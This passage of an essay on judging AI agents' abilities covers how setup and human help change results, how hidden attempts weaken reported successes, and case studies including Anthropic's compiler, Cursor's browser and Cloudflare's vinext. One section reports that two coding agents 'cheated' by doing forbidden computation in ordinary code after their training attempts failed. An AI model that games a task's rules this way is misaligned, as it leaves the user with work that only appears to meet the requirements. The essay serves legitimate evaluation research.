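- The prompt and the information in it: a good description of the task saves the agent from guessing, but a hint towards a poor method can make it overlook a better one.
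- Tools: an agent that can test its own work will catch more mistakes, but it may also rely on a bad tool for something it could have done better alone.
- Practice runs: evaluators can find faults in the setup before the attempt that counts, as Kapoor and colleagues did with two dry runs of their app test. But a system can end up fitted to the practice version of a task. KAIST, which won the robotics finals, had trouble because DARPA's drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with.
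- Time and money: a larger budget lets an agent try more ideas, or go further with a bad one.
- The scaffold: one that makes the model review its work may rescue a weak first attempt, while one that crashes or suits a different model may ruin a good one.
- Help during the run: a person can clear an obstacle, suggest the key idea or give bad advice.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that once people can intervene, it is hard to separate the agent's performance from the help it received. Help given before the run creates the same problem but is harder to see. An observer can count interventions, but a long and clever prompt looks like part of the task.

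### Varying the setup on purpose

Luis Wiedmann, Leander Girrbach and two colleagues tried to measure these effects in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* by testing agents with every combination of five settings. The agents had four scientific tasks: estimating the redshift of distant galaxies from images (how far the expansion of the universe had stretched their light), predicting how RNA molecules fold, identifying promoters (stretches of DNA that help switch genes on), and answering multiple-choice questions about astronomy. For each task, the agent's computer held a specialist model, a program trained for that kind of work. The agent had to find it, decide whether to use it and write the code to run it.

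The five settings were:

- Information: nothing beyond the task, the name of the right specialist model, instructions for loading it as well, or a full recipe for the task.
- Reasoning: none, reasoning that the scaffold discarded after each step, or reasoning that it kept.
- Checking: four levels of instruction, from no mention of checking to an order not to submit an answer without convincing evidence.
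- Time: 5, 10 or 20 minutes.
- Model: a small, medium or large version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

That makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations. The researchers ran each one five times on each of the four tasks, for 8,640 runs, and further experiments brought the total to 18,240. The study could be this large because the runs were short and cost less than 50 cents each on average.

On three of the tasks, the specialist model was better than the general model working alone. There the researchers scored each run by how much of the gap the agent closed:

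G = (S − B) / (R − B)

Here S is the agent's score, B is the general model's score without any tools, and R is the specialist's score when the researchers ran it properly. An agent scores 1 if it gets as much out of the specialist as the researchers did.

They then compared the average G at each level of a setting. The table gives the difference between the best and worst averages, divided by the typical variation between repeats of an identical setup. A value of 1 means that changing the setting could move the average by about as much as a single run typically varies by chance.

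| Setting | DNA promoters | Galaxy redshift | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model size | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Instructions to check | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information mattered most on every task. On the redshift task, agents with no extra information usually did worse than they would have by guessing the average for every galaxy. With the full recipe, every run that finished matched the specialist's score exactly. Extra time did not make up for the lack of the recipe. Agents without any information scored lower on average with 20 minutes than with five, perhaps because they used the time to pursue a wrong approach further.

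Luck also mattered, accounting for about 54% of the variation in scores among runs that made a genuine attempt. That share rose to about 61% when the researchers included the runs that went badly wrong.

Giving agents more information could also lower their scores. On the astronomy questions, the general model alone got 96.7% right, while the specialist got 67.1%. The best strategy was to ignore the specialist, but 99.8% of runs used it, and the agents averaged 68.5%. Those with the full recipe for running the specialist did worst, at about 62%. An evaluator who saw only the agents' scores would greatly underestimate what the general model knew about astronomy.

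The size of each effect in this study depends on how far the researchers moved the setting, so the results don't show that information generally matters more than the model. Going from no information to a complete recipe is an enormous change, because the recipe contains much of what the task was meant to test. Going from 5 minutes to 20, or from a small to a large model of the same family and generation, is a more modest change. If the researchers had included a model from 2023, model choice might well have had the largest effect. The 54% also depends on these choices, because luck would have accounted for a larger share of the variation across a narrower range of setups.

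The order also depended on the model. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Step-3.7-Flash, from a different company, information still mattered most. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, time mattered more than information on all three tasks. The five-minute limit is much shorter than the days or weeks of an open-world evaluation.

By contrast, *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that the choice of model mattered more than the design of the scaffold. It compared coding agents on the same programming tasks, so that differences in difficulty couldn't distort the result. The two findings are compatible, because when all the setups are good, most of the remaining difference comes from the models. Coding agents have had years of competition, so most of their scaffolds are probably decent, and every agent gets the same description of the problem.

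### The same model with a different setup

A simpler way to see what people contribute is to keep the same model and change the setup around it. One example comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems that each require a full proof. Soon after the event, MathArena, a group that tests language models on competition mathematics, gave the problems to publicly available models. It let each model write 32 solutions to every problem and pick the best. None of the models scored high enough for a bronze medal.

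Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reached gold-medal standard with three available models, without retraining any of them. In their scaffold, the model writes a proof and then tries to improve it. The scaffold then prompts the model to act as a strict examiner and list every error and gap. The model revises the proof, and the cycle repeats. The scaffold accepts a proof only after it has passed this check five times. If an attempt fails, the procedure can start again.

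| Model | MathArena's test | With Huang and Yang's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 85.7% |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 85.7% |

Each model solved five of the six problems. (The 85.7% corresponds to 36 of the 42 points, one more than five perfect solutions would earn.)

Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, which isn't enough for a typical IMO problem, and it nearly always ran out. The scaffold helped partly by splitting the work into several requests, which gave the model more tokens to reason with. MathArena's low score was therefore partly a result of the per-request limit.

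Different people ran the two tests, and Huang and Yang don't say how much computing each of their solutions took, so some of the improvement may come from using more computing. GPT-5 also came out after the olympiad, and its training data could have included the problems, although that would have helped it in both tests. In a more convincing later test, MathArena itself ran the scaffold with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a new contest for university students, held after Huang and Yang had published their code. The model scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the scaffold, which moved it from 92nd place to 3rd in a field of 434 people.

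The three models' IMO scores differed by up to 17 points without the scaffold but were equal with it, so their ranking depended on the setup. They may have tied partly because the problems were too easy or too hard to separate them, since all three models could solve five and none could solve the other.

A better setup can also separate models that looked alike. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested agents on obscure languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands and is very laborious to write by hand. The strongest agents didn't write it by hand. They wrote a program in a familiar language that generated the Brainfuck code for them. The researchers then tried to pass this strategy on to weaker agents, first as written advice and then as a library of working helper code. The table shows how many of 80 problems each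 agent solved:

| Model | No help | Written advice | Helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed equally bad at this without help, but with the helper code, one solved 53 problems and the other 7.

The advice had very little effect. Wiedmann and colleagues saw something similar when they told agents to check their answers. Even the strictest instruction raised the share of runs that compared answers with known results only from 19% to 22%. Giving the agents a tool that scored an answer on request roughly tripled that share. An evaluator who has only added a line to the prompt may believe she has tried much harder to elicit an ability than she has.

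But the helper code did some of the work itself, so whoever wrote the library deserves part of the credit for the score of 64, just as IHMC's operators deserved part of the credit for its eight points. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same library and still failed, so success also depended on the model's ability to use it.

### When the help is a conversation

In March 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher and a member of the group behind the app test, described a messier case in *Can You Train a Computer?* He asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to build a small neural network that works as a general-purpose computer. The network had to run programs in a language with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different line if the result is zero or less. The agents could train the network or set its internal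 numbers by hand, but they couldn't use ordinary program code to do the calculation. One of his students had tried to train such a network some years earlier and given up after a couple of weeks.

Both agents tried training a network, failed and then cheated. Codex surrounded the network with ordinary code that did the important steps. Claude Code at first did the arithmetic in ordinary code too. When Papailiopoulos challenged it, Claude Code built a legitimate network by setting the numbers by hand. That network passed his tests but didn't answer his main question, which was whether training could produce such a network.

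He then began to guide them. He sent Codex about 26 messages, mostly telling it to try a bigger model, train for longer or not give up. He sent Claude Code 22, and some contained real ideas. Claude Code had been treating every possible number as a separate symbol, which required about 65,000 symbols. Papailiopoulos suggested breaking numbers into bytes, which cut this to 256, and he thinks this was arguably the main reason the training worked. The finished network ran programs it had never seen, such as division and square roots, passing more than 99.5% of about 800 tests. Codex never produced a network that met his standard without forbidden code.

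Papailiopoulos doesn't consider this a win for Claude Code, and says that as a reviewer he would turn down the comparison "as confounded". Codex got worse advice and was attempting a harder version of the problem, with numbers up to about 8 million, while Claude Code's network only had to handle numbers up to about 128. He is fairly confident that Codex would have succeeded with the same guidance, but he hasn't tested this.

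Even for Claude Code, the before-and-after comparison is only suggestive, because there was only one attempt of each kind and the guided one had more time as well as better advice. But his account shows, as a bare report of success would not, that the agent did all the engineering and that a person who had thought about the problem for years supplied at least one of the ideas it depended on.

### How much help is fair?

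The right amount of elicitation depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the question is what a determined person could do with a system, evaluators should try as hard as that person would. A spammer who wants to flood an app store won't stop at the default settings. Kapoor and colleagues spent eight hours of human work and $50 on their setup, and the spammer would have to spend that only once. A test with little elicitation would miss the problem, and the store's owner wouldn't learn of it until the spam arrived.

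Good setups also spread. Huang and Yang needed long experience with the prompts to build theirs, but they published the code, so anyone can download it. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' argument that an ability that needs favourable conditions today may soon be common.

However, this argument applies only to help that other people can reuse. Huang and Yang's scaffold worked on a contest that didn't exist when they published it, so it contains something more general than hints about particular problems. The suggestion to use bytes solved a difficulty in one project. Someone with a different research problem would need a different idea, and might not have an expert to supply it. An agent's success with help specific to one project shows what the agent and that expert can do together, but it is weak evidence that the agent could do similar work for other people.

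Heavy elicitation is misleading when the question is what a model does by default, because most people type a request and take what comes back. A firm that reads about a model scoring 85.7% on olympiad problems, and then gives its staff the plain model, may be buying something closer to the 31.6%. But ordinary products increasingly come with good scaffolds built in, so a test of the bare model may underestimate what customers get.

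Comparing models is harder still, because if each company builds the setup for its own model, the winner may just have better engineers. The Center for AI Safety removes that advantage by using one setup for every model, but a common setup still favors some models over others. In Wiedmann and colleagues' study, a five-minute limit would have hurt Claude Sonnet 5 much more than the Qwen models, while withholding information would usually have hurt the Qwen models more. Testing each model with several setups costs more but is better, and a ranking that holds across all of them is much more reliable than one from a single setup.

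Weak elicitation makes failures harder to interpret than successes. A success shows that at least one setup works, however much help it involved, but a failure is evidence about the system itself only to the extent that people tried seriously to find a better setup. HKU's score of zero was poor evidence about Atlas, and the missing medals at the 2025 olympiad were poor evidence about the models' mathematical ability.

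Kirgis and colleagues' two rejected research papers are stronger evidence because the researchers tried hard to get better work, though another team might have found a scaffold that worked. The same reservation applies to Claude Haiku 4.5's difficulty with Brainfuck. It solved 4 of 80 problems without the helper code and 7 with it. The second result is much better evidence of a limit in the model, because the same code raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 5 to 53.

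## Which attempts are reported, and how does that change what a success means?

The people who prepare a robot or an agent usually decide which of its attempts the public hears about. After the DARPA Robotics Challenge, Atkeson and colleagues wrote that there was "something wrong with robotics". The field had produced many videos of robots performing convincingly, but at the finals, where the researchers "did not control the test", most robots did badly and often fell, including older designs that their builders had tested thoroughly.

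One possible explanation is selective reporting, which means choosing which attempts to publish based on how they turned out. A team can film its robot twenty times and post the best take, which is one reason to distrust what Behnke called "proof by video".

But the robots may have worked that well at home. At the finals, WPI-CMU had to adjust settings that had been very stable on its replica of the course, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time. In another DARPA project, on walking robots, behaviours that worked perfectly in the teams' laboratories failed or became erratic on a supposedly identical setup at DARPA's test site. A team with this problem could publish every run it made at home and still overstate how well its robot would work elsewhere. At the finals, the teams lost control of both the conditions and which attempts people saw, so the results don't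 show how much each kind of control had mattered.

### What a competition puts on record

DARPA announced the finals in advance and held them in public, so everyone could see CHIMP's bad second day as well as its good first one. If Carnegie Mellon had filmed the same two runs in its own laboratory, it could have published only the first.

Organizers can't make a team enter, though. Schaft won the trials in December 2013 but did not compete in the finals, so the finals don't show how its robot would have done.

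The organisers can also change the task. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* compares the finals with the plan DARPA published in 2012 and finds that DARPA had made all but one of the eight tasks easier. Robots had to climb four stairs instead of a ladder, and cut a small hole in a wall instead of breaking through a concrete one. A surprise task replaced connecting a hose, and on the second day it was to move a plug held in place by magnets. KAIST and IHMC earned their perfect scores on this easier course.

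Teams could also enter the competition without having practised what they would have to do in public. DARPA did not allow safety ropes at the rehearsal, and Atkeson and colleagues report that IHMC and WPI-CMU skipped most of the tasks there. WPI-CMU feared that a fall would wreck its robot. According to Popular Science, no team had fully rehearsed falling and getting up without a rope before it arrived at the finals. Some of the public runs were close to first attempts, whereas a laboratory video may show a robot's best take after weeks of practice.

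People also remember only some of what happens at a public event. IEEE Spectrum's compilation of falling robots had 1.4 million views in its first month, and DARPA's own compilation had 140,000. A Popular Science article described short clips of robots falling over as the biggest news from the event. The writer's father-in-law remembered only that the Pentagon had held a contest where a bunch of robots fell down.

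A compilation of falls is as selective as a film of one good run. The 23 teams made up to 46 runs between them, each lasting up to an hour, and a viewer can't tell from a short video how often the robots fell. Robohub's *Don’t be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA’s Robotics Challenge* (2015) adds that there were few falls to film at the 2013 trials because ropes caught the robots. For 2015, DARPA made the test harder by removing the ropes and reducing remote control, so someone who had seen only the videos might have concluded that the robots had got worse.

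### How hidden attempts weaken a success

Suppose a new agent succeeds at some long task either 80% of the time or 5% of the time, and we think the two are equally likely. The developer announces a single run in advance, and it succeeds. A strong agent had an 80% chance of doing this and a weak one had a 5% chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, tells us to multiply the odds we started with by the ratio of these two chances:

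1 × 0.80 / 0.05 = 16

The odds are now 16 to 1 that the agent is strong, a probability of 94%.

Now suppose the developer runs the agent in private up to twenty times, stops at the first success and publishes only that run. The published run might look exactly the same. But a weak agent has a good chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be weak or strong, and we learn only that it succeeded at least once in 20 attempts. A strong agent is almost certain to do so, but a weak one also has a 64% chance. The odds that the agent is strong are therefore only about 1.6 to 1. The success has raised the probability that it is strong from 50% to 61%, so we have learned very little. The two chances of success are the agents' pass@20, and nearly any agent that can do the task at all will have a high pass@k if k is large enough.

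| Most tries the developer would make | Odds that the agent is strong | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 3 | 7 to 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 4.4 to 1 | 82% |
| 10 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 20 | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| 50 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |

What counts here is how many tries the developer was prepared to make. If we don't know whether the first one worked, a success from a developer who would have made twenty tries is weak evidence even if it did come first. If the developer tells us, we can do much better. A success on the first of twenty possible tries restores the odds to 16 to 1. A success on the third, after two failures, is slightly better evidence for a weak agent than for a strong one, because a strong agent would seldom fail twice in a row:

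(0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.7

Even a moderate suspicion of hidden attempts makes a published success much weaker evidence. Suppose we think the developer was equally likely to have planned only one run or to have been willing to make up to twenty. The odds after a published success are then about 2.6 to 1, much closer to the 1.6 for up to twenty runs than to the 16 for a single run.

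Reported successes can mislead readers even when nobody hides anything. If twenty companies each try an ambitious project once, each with a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one will succeed. A company that succeeds can honestly report that it did so on its first attempt. Those that fail have little reason to write a blog post, so readers hear only about the success.

One genuine success is enough for an existence proof, however many other attempts were hidden. Cost limits how many attempts a developer is likely to have hidden. Twenty projects like Anthropic's compiler would cost about $400,000 in model use, which a large AI company could afford but would probably not spend casually. For long projects, it is more likely that people tried several setups before finding one that worked.

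### Anthropic's compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reported in February 2026 that 16 agents had written a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks without internet access. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, at a cost of just under $20,000.

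Carlini reported that most of his effort went into the tests and the feedback the agents received. At one point all 16 agents were stuck on the same bug compiling Linux and kept overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler. If Linux failed, the fault had to involve those remaining files, so each agent could look for bugs in a different part. The $20,000 doesn't include the cost of Carlini's time.

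He also disclosed failures by earlier Claude models on the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test collections but couldn't compile any large real project. He lists among the limitations that the compiler relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and that the demonstration video used GCC's tools for the last steps of turning code into a program. He tried hard to fix several of these limitations but didn't fully succeed. He doesn't say how many times he ran the project with Opus 4.6.

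The most informative outside check came from Regehr (2026), whose research group wrote Csmith and YARPGen, which test compilers on randomly generated code. Users had already reported that Anthropic's compiler incorrectly compiled 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen. In these cases the compiler gives no warning, and the compiled program does the wrong thing.

The 99% pass rate on Carlini's tests is compatible with the 5 to 14% error rate on random programs. The agents had spent much of the two weeks fixing whatever failed in Carlini's tests, but the random programs were new to them.

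Regehr then had OpenAI's Codex fix the errors that YARPGen found. After 11 fixes, neither tool found another error in about 200,000 programs each. By the same arithmetic as for an unbroken string of successes, the repaired compiler's error rate on programs like these is below about 1 in 67,000. Regehr had thought the compiler might be too specialised for its original tests for anyone to repair, but this turned out to be wrong. He still considered it useless as a prototype for people who work on professional compilers. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, known for the widely used LLVM and Clang compiler projects, was generally impressed.

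Regehr and Lattner were judging the finished compiler, and none of the criticism was about hidden attempts. A compiler can be remarkable as the work of agents even if no professional would use it. Kapoor and colleagues' complaint that the project had no clear target seems a little harsh, because Carlini wrote that he wanted to find what models could "just barely achieve". But a reader who saw only that agents had built a compiler for Linux could easily have expected a usable product.

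### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Lin announced in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had worked for close to a week on building a web browser "from scratch" and written more than a million lines of code. Lin linked to the code and included a short recording of the browser, but didn't give instructions for building it, define success or say how many attempts Cursor had made. Cursor's chief executive wrote on X that the browser "kind of works", and Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the message drew more than 6 million views. A Cursor engineer told Goldman that he wouldn't replace Chrome with the browser.

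Two days after the announcement, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) published *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*. The blogger had tried to build the browser and got 34 errors, then checked the last 100 saved versions of the code and could not find one that built cleanly. The blogger also noted that Lin never claimed the browser worked, although Lin's post gave that impression.

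Lin later explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the errors were partly deliberate. He wrote that when the system required perfect code at every step, one small mistake could halt hundreds of agents. Cursor therefore let agents save code with small errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. Lin also wrote that a system like this needs a final, cleaned-up version before release. The blogger had looked for such a version and not found one.

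The blogger was probably wrong to suspect that the browser had never worked. Earlier in the project, the agents had checked their progress using screenshots of pages the browser had drawn, which they could only do if it ran. Cursor added build instructions within days, and *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), a post with the same title as Lin's, describes following them. During Willison's interview with Lin, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), the browser loaded Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. The agents had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because they hadn't finished support for it.

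"From scratch" was also too strong, because the agents had used an existing library for part of the page layout and another for JavaScript. Lin told Willison that he had never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves.

Selection played a larger part here than in the argument over the compiler, although few people complained about it. According to Goldman's headline, the agents had worked for a week "with no human help". That was true of the run itself, because Lin's system gave people no way to steer the agents once they had started. But Lin had begun the project in November, and a single agent and several ways of organising a group had already failed at it. Between runs, Cursor's researchers rewrote the instructions whenever they saw poor results. The original post described some of the failed designs, and Lin's later post described more, but neither gave the number of runs.

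Cursor changed the system after each failure, unlike in the example above, where the agent's chance of success stayed the same across all twenty hidden tries. The last version may therefore have been much better than the first. It may also have been lucky, and a second run with nothing changed would have helped to show whether it was. Lin does describe a later run with stricter instructions, in which the agents restructured the code, left it badly broken and got it working again within a few days. This is some evidence that the first success was not a fluke. The week of unattended work still understates the effort behind the browser, because months of human experiments came before it.

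Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that the blogger, embedding-shapes, also built a browser, by directing a single Codex agent for three days. It was simpler than Cursor's, with 20,000 lines of code, and could display web pages without outside libraries in its programming language. This is also an existence proof, and it weakens the impression, left by Cursor's announcement, that a million lines of code and many agents showed how much had been achieved. Lin had set out to test whether large groups of agents can work together for a week, and this result doesn't contradict his main finding that they can. He told Willison that the browser was only the example he used to develop the system for coordinating agents.

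### Cloudflare's version of Next.js

Vercel maintains Next.js, a popular toolkit for building websites. Websites built with it are easiest to run on Vercel's servers, and Vercel's competitor Cloudflare wanted a version that would run well elsewhere. In February 2026, Faulkner announced in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that one engineer and an AI model had produced such a version, called vinext, for about $1,100 in model use. He called it a "drop-in replacement" and said that it covered 94% of the functions Next.js offers programmers and that customers were already running it in production.

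Faulkner disclosed more about human help than Cursor had. He spent a couple of hours planning the design with the model, then directed it through more than 800 sessions. Some of its work was wrong, and he regularly had to redirect it. He also credited Next.js's extensive documentation and its thousands of tests, many of which he could reuse, as well as Vite, an existing tool that provided much of the underlying functionality. He wrote that the project would not have gone nearly as well if any one of these had been missing. He mentioned that Cloudflare had once tried and failed to build something similar.

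The complaints were about what Faulkner's claims meant. Gergely pointed out in *The Pulse* that the production customer was running vinext on a beta site, and that readers of Faulkner's post learned this only after more than 1,000 words. Faulkner also called vinext experimental in that part of the post. Cloudflare had published the caveat, but most people who saw only the opening would have missed it.

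The 94% figure was less reliable than it sounded. On X, feedthejim, writing from Vercel's side, said that Cloudflare had written and scored the 52-item checklist behind it, and had counted partial support. Forty-nine items out of 52 would give 94%. Vercel's own tests for Next.js contain 13,708 cases. If a function can count as covered when it only partly works, many of the difficult cases may be in the 94% rather than in the missing 6%, where Gergely had assumed they were.

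Other critics looked for security holes. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch (rauchg), announced that his company had confirmed seven, two of them critical. Rauch had an obvious interest in finding fault with a competitor, but *vinext* (2026), by the security company Hacktron, lists 24 problems that Hacktron's staff had checked by hand, a few of them minor. Faulkner's version had passed more than 2,000 automatic tests, but most of those checked whether it worked as intended and were unlikely to reveal security holes.

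The choice of project was also a form of selection, though harder to notice. Gergely estimated that AI had made this job at least 100 times faster, but said that people report an average efficiency gain of about 10% from using AI tools. Both figures could be right. Working from an existing product with good documentation and thousands of ready-made tests is close to an ideal job for an agent, as Faulkner said. A company that expected a similar speed-up on its ordinary work would probably be disappointed, even if Cloudflare had succeeded on its first try.

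### What critics can check

In all three cases, the public argument was mainly about what the result was worth, perhaps because outsiders could examine it. Carlini, Lin and Faulkner all published their code, so anyone could try to build the browser or test the compiler on random programs. But nobody outside the companies could count the earlier runs, so the lack of complaints about hidden failures is weak evidence that there were none.

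Kapoor and colleagues gave more detail about their app experiment, explaining that neither of their two dry runs had involved Apple's submission or review process. The published run was therefore the agent's first attempt at the part they wanted to test. Readers have to take their word for this, but the claim is specific enough that someone could show it to be false.

### Reports with a denominator

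To calculate a success rate, readers need to know how many cases the successes came from. Regehr reports 14 errors out of 101 programs that the compiler translated. These figures show how reliable this compiler was, but not how often a team of agents would manage to build one.

A company could publish its agents' success rate over all the work that its staff give them. This would be much better evidence of everyday performance than a showcase, because the rate would include failures and the company could not raise it by picking out a few impressive runs.

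However, the staff would still choose which tasks to hand over. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If a fifth of the tasks are easy, the overall rate is 30%. If the staff learn what agents are good at and raise the share of easy tasks to three fifths, the overall rate rises to 50%, although the agents have not improved. The overall rate would also leave out work that the staff never gave to an agent because they expected it to fail.

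One way around this is to take the list of tasks from somewhere else. For example, someone could rank open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and then count how many of the top 100 problems AI systems have solved.

If an AI company lists the problems its models have solved, the list contains only successes. A ranking of problems by how often papers mention them would also include unsolved problems, and the companies would not control which ones appeared. Solving a problem probably prompts new papers about it, so the ranking would be fairest if it counted only mentions from before the problem was solved.

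Failed attempts don't make a correct proof any less correct, but they matter for predicting what happens next. A count of solved problems out of all problems wouldn't show how many runs each solution took, what those runs cost, or how many of the unsolved problems AI systems have already tried. If they have tried nearly all of them, the remaining problems may be much harder and progress may slow down, but if they have tried only a few, many more solutions could follow soon.

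## Which of robotics' remedies work for AI agents?

### Running the test again

Roboticists need a closed course, a free day and an undamaged car to repeat a desert race. Repeating an AI agent's run mostly takes money, because an evaluator can start any number of copies from the same saved state at the same time.

The cost of repeating runs depends on the task. Detecting the difference between an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time takes about 93 runs of each, or 186 in all. In Kapoor and colleagues' app experiment, the whole process cost $1,000, so 186 runs would cost $186,000. Building and submitting the app, without the long wait for Apple's reply, cost only $25, which would bring the total down to $4,650.

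Copies also save time, since 186 runs with a ten-day wait each would take more than five years if done one after another. But nobody can copy Apple's reviewers, so a copied version would have to stop just before submission and leave out the review.

An evaluator can save more by stopping once the answer is clear, as long as she fixes the stopping rule beforehand. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first statistically significant difference is a mistake, because each check is another chance for random variation to look like a real difference. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good agents rises from 5% to about 14%.

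One workable rule is to run the agents in pairs, ignore the pairs in which both succeed or both fail, and stop when one agent has won four more pairs than the other. With success rates of 70% and 50%, the better agent wins 70% of the pairs that have a winner. The chance that it gets four ahead first is:

1 / (1 + (0.3 / 0.7)⁴) ≈ 97%

This takes about 19 pairs on average, which would cost $38,000 at the higher price and $950 at the lower one. The rule is useful for choosing an agent, but it eventually produces a winner even when the agents are equally good, so a developer couldn't use it to prove that a new agent is better. A rule that also limits false alarms to 5% saves less, about a third of the 93 runs on average.

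Being able to copy an agent doesn't make its results easier to judge. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair security holes in software without human help. Afterwards they had Claude Code try to repair each of the contest's 63 planted holes in three separate runs. The model use cost $119.53, but checking the repairs by hand took a person-week. The checking was necessary because 20 of the 53 repairs that passed every automatic test were wrong. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, similarly describes a model that submitted work on every attempt but solved only 44% of the tasks according to an outside check. More runs reduce the random variation in a score, but they don't correct errors caused by a faulty check.

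### A fixed opponent

RoboCup's simulation league found a way to measure progress from one year to the next. At the 2016 tournament, all 18 teams played one game each against WrightEagle's 2015 program, which had won the year before. Only the two eventual finalists, Gliders and Helios, beat it. Prokopenko, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League*, then had the top eight teams play it 1,000 times each. The table gives some of the results, with the 2016 team's goals first:

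| 2016 team | Single game against the 2015 champion | Average of 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Gliders | 1–0 | 1.8–1.4 |
| Helios | 2–1 | 1.7–1.3 |
| Shiraz | 2–3 | 0.8–4.0 |
| MT2016 | 0–4 | 0.0–5.9 |
| Fury | 2–11 | 0.4–4.8 |

The single games identified the two strongest teams but were unreliable for judging the others. Shiraz seemed nearly as good as the old champion, and Fury seemed much worse than MT2016, although Fury usually did slightly better.

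Prokopenko and colleagues also had the six champions from 2011 to 2016 play one another. The final table ranked them exactly by year, newest first, which would happen by chance only once in 720 times. Progress was uneven, though. The 2014 and 2015 champions were almost level, and the 2011 champion slightly outscored the 2013 one over their 1,000 games.

The equivalent for a one-off test of an AI agent is to give an older model the same task. If the older model succeeds too, the new model's success isn't a sign of progress. Carlini made this kind of comparison in his report on the compiler, where he described how far earlier Claude models had got.

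A few runs of each model can be enough to tell them apart if the difference is large. Suppose the new model succeeds every time and the old one never does. If the models were equally good, the chance that all the successes would come from the new one would be 1 in 2 with one run each, 1 in 20 with three, and 1 in 252 with five.

The comparison is simpler for agents than for football teams in one way, because two agents that attempt the same task separately don't affect each other. In football, team A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. But the older model needs a fair setup, which may require an extra run in the scaffold that suits it best.

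A simple tool can serve as the reference as well. Plain fuzzing is an old technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on the 63 security holes from the Cyber Challenge, it found 34. They concluded that a system that reliably applied a few standard techniques like this would have finished in the top three. Without the comparison, people could easily have taken a high score for a sign of unusual ingenuity. Zhang and colleagues want organisers of future contests to enter baseline systems of their own.

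### Equal budgets

DARPA gave seven teams in its Robotics Challenge the same robot, but it funded the competing teams unequally. The organisers Pippine, Strauss and colleagues (2017) report in *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* that in the first phase some teams received about $1.8 million each and others at most $375,000, while more than a hundred funded themselves. They also noticed that most teams that had stable hardware sooner did better.

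The AI Cyber Challenge had more even rules. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked unattended for about 143 hours on 53 software projects. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. On the internet, the systems could reach only approved models and the resources they needed to run, according to the winning team's *ATLANTIS* (2025). Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) describes three unscored practice rounds before the final, the first of which had separate limits of $20,000 for computing and $10,000 for models.

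Between them, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted holes and repaired 43, as DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports. The teams' scores were far apart:

| Team | Points for finding holes | Points for repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 |
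| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

(The totals include points for two smaller jobs, minus penalties for wrong answers.)

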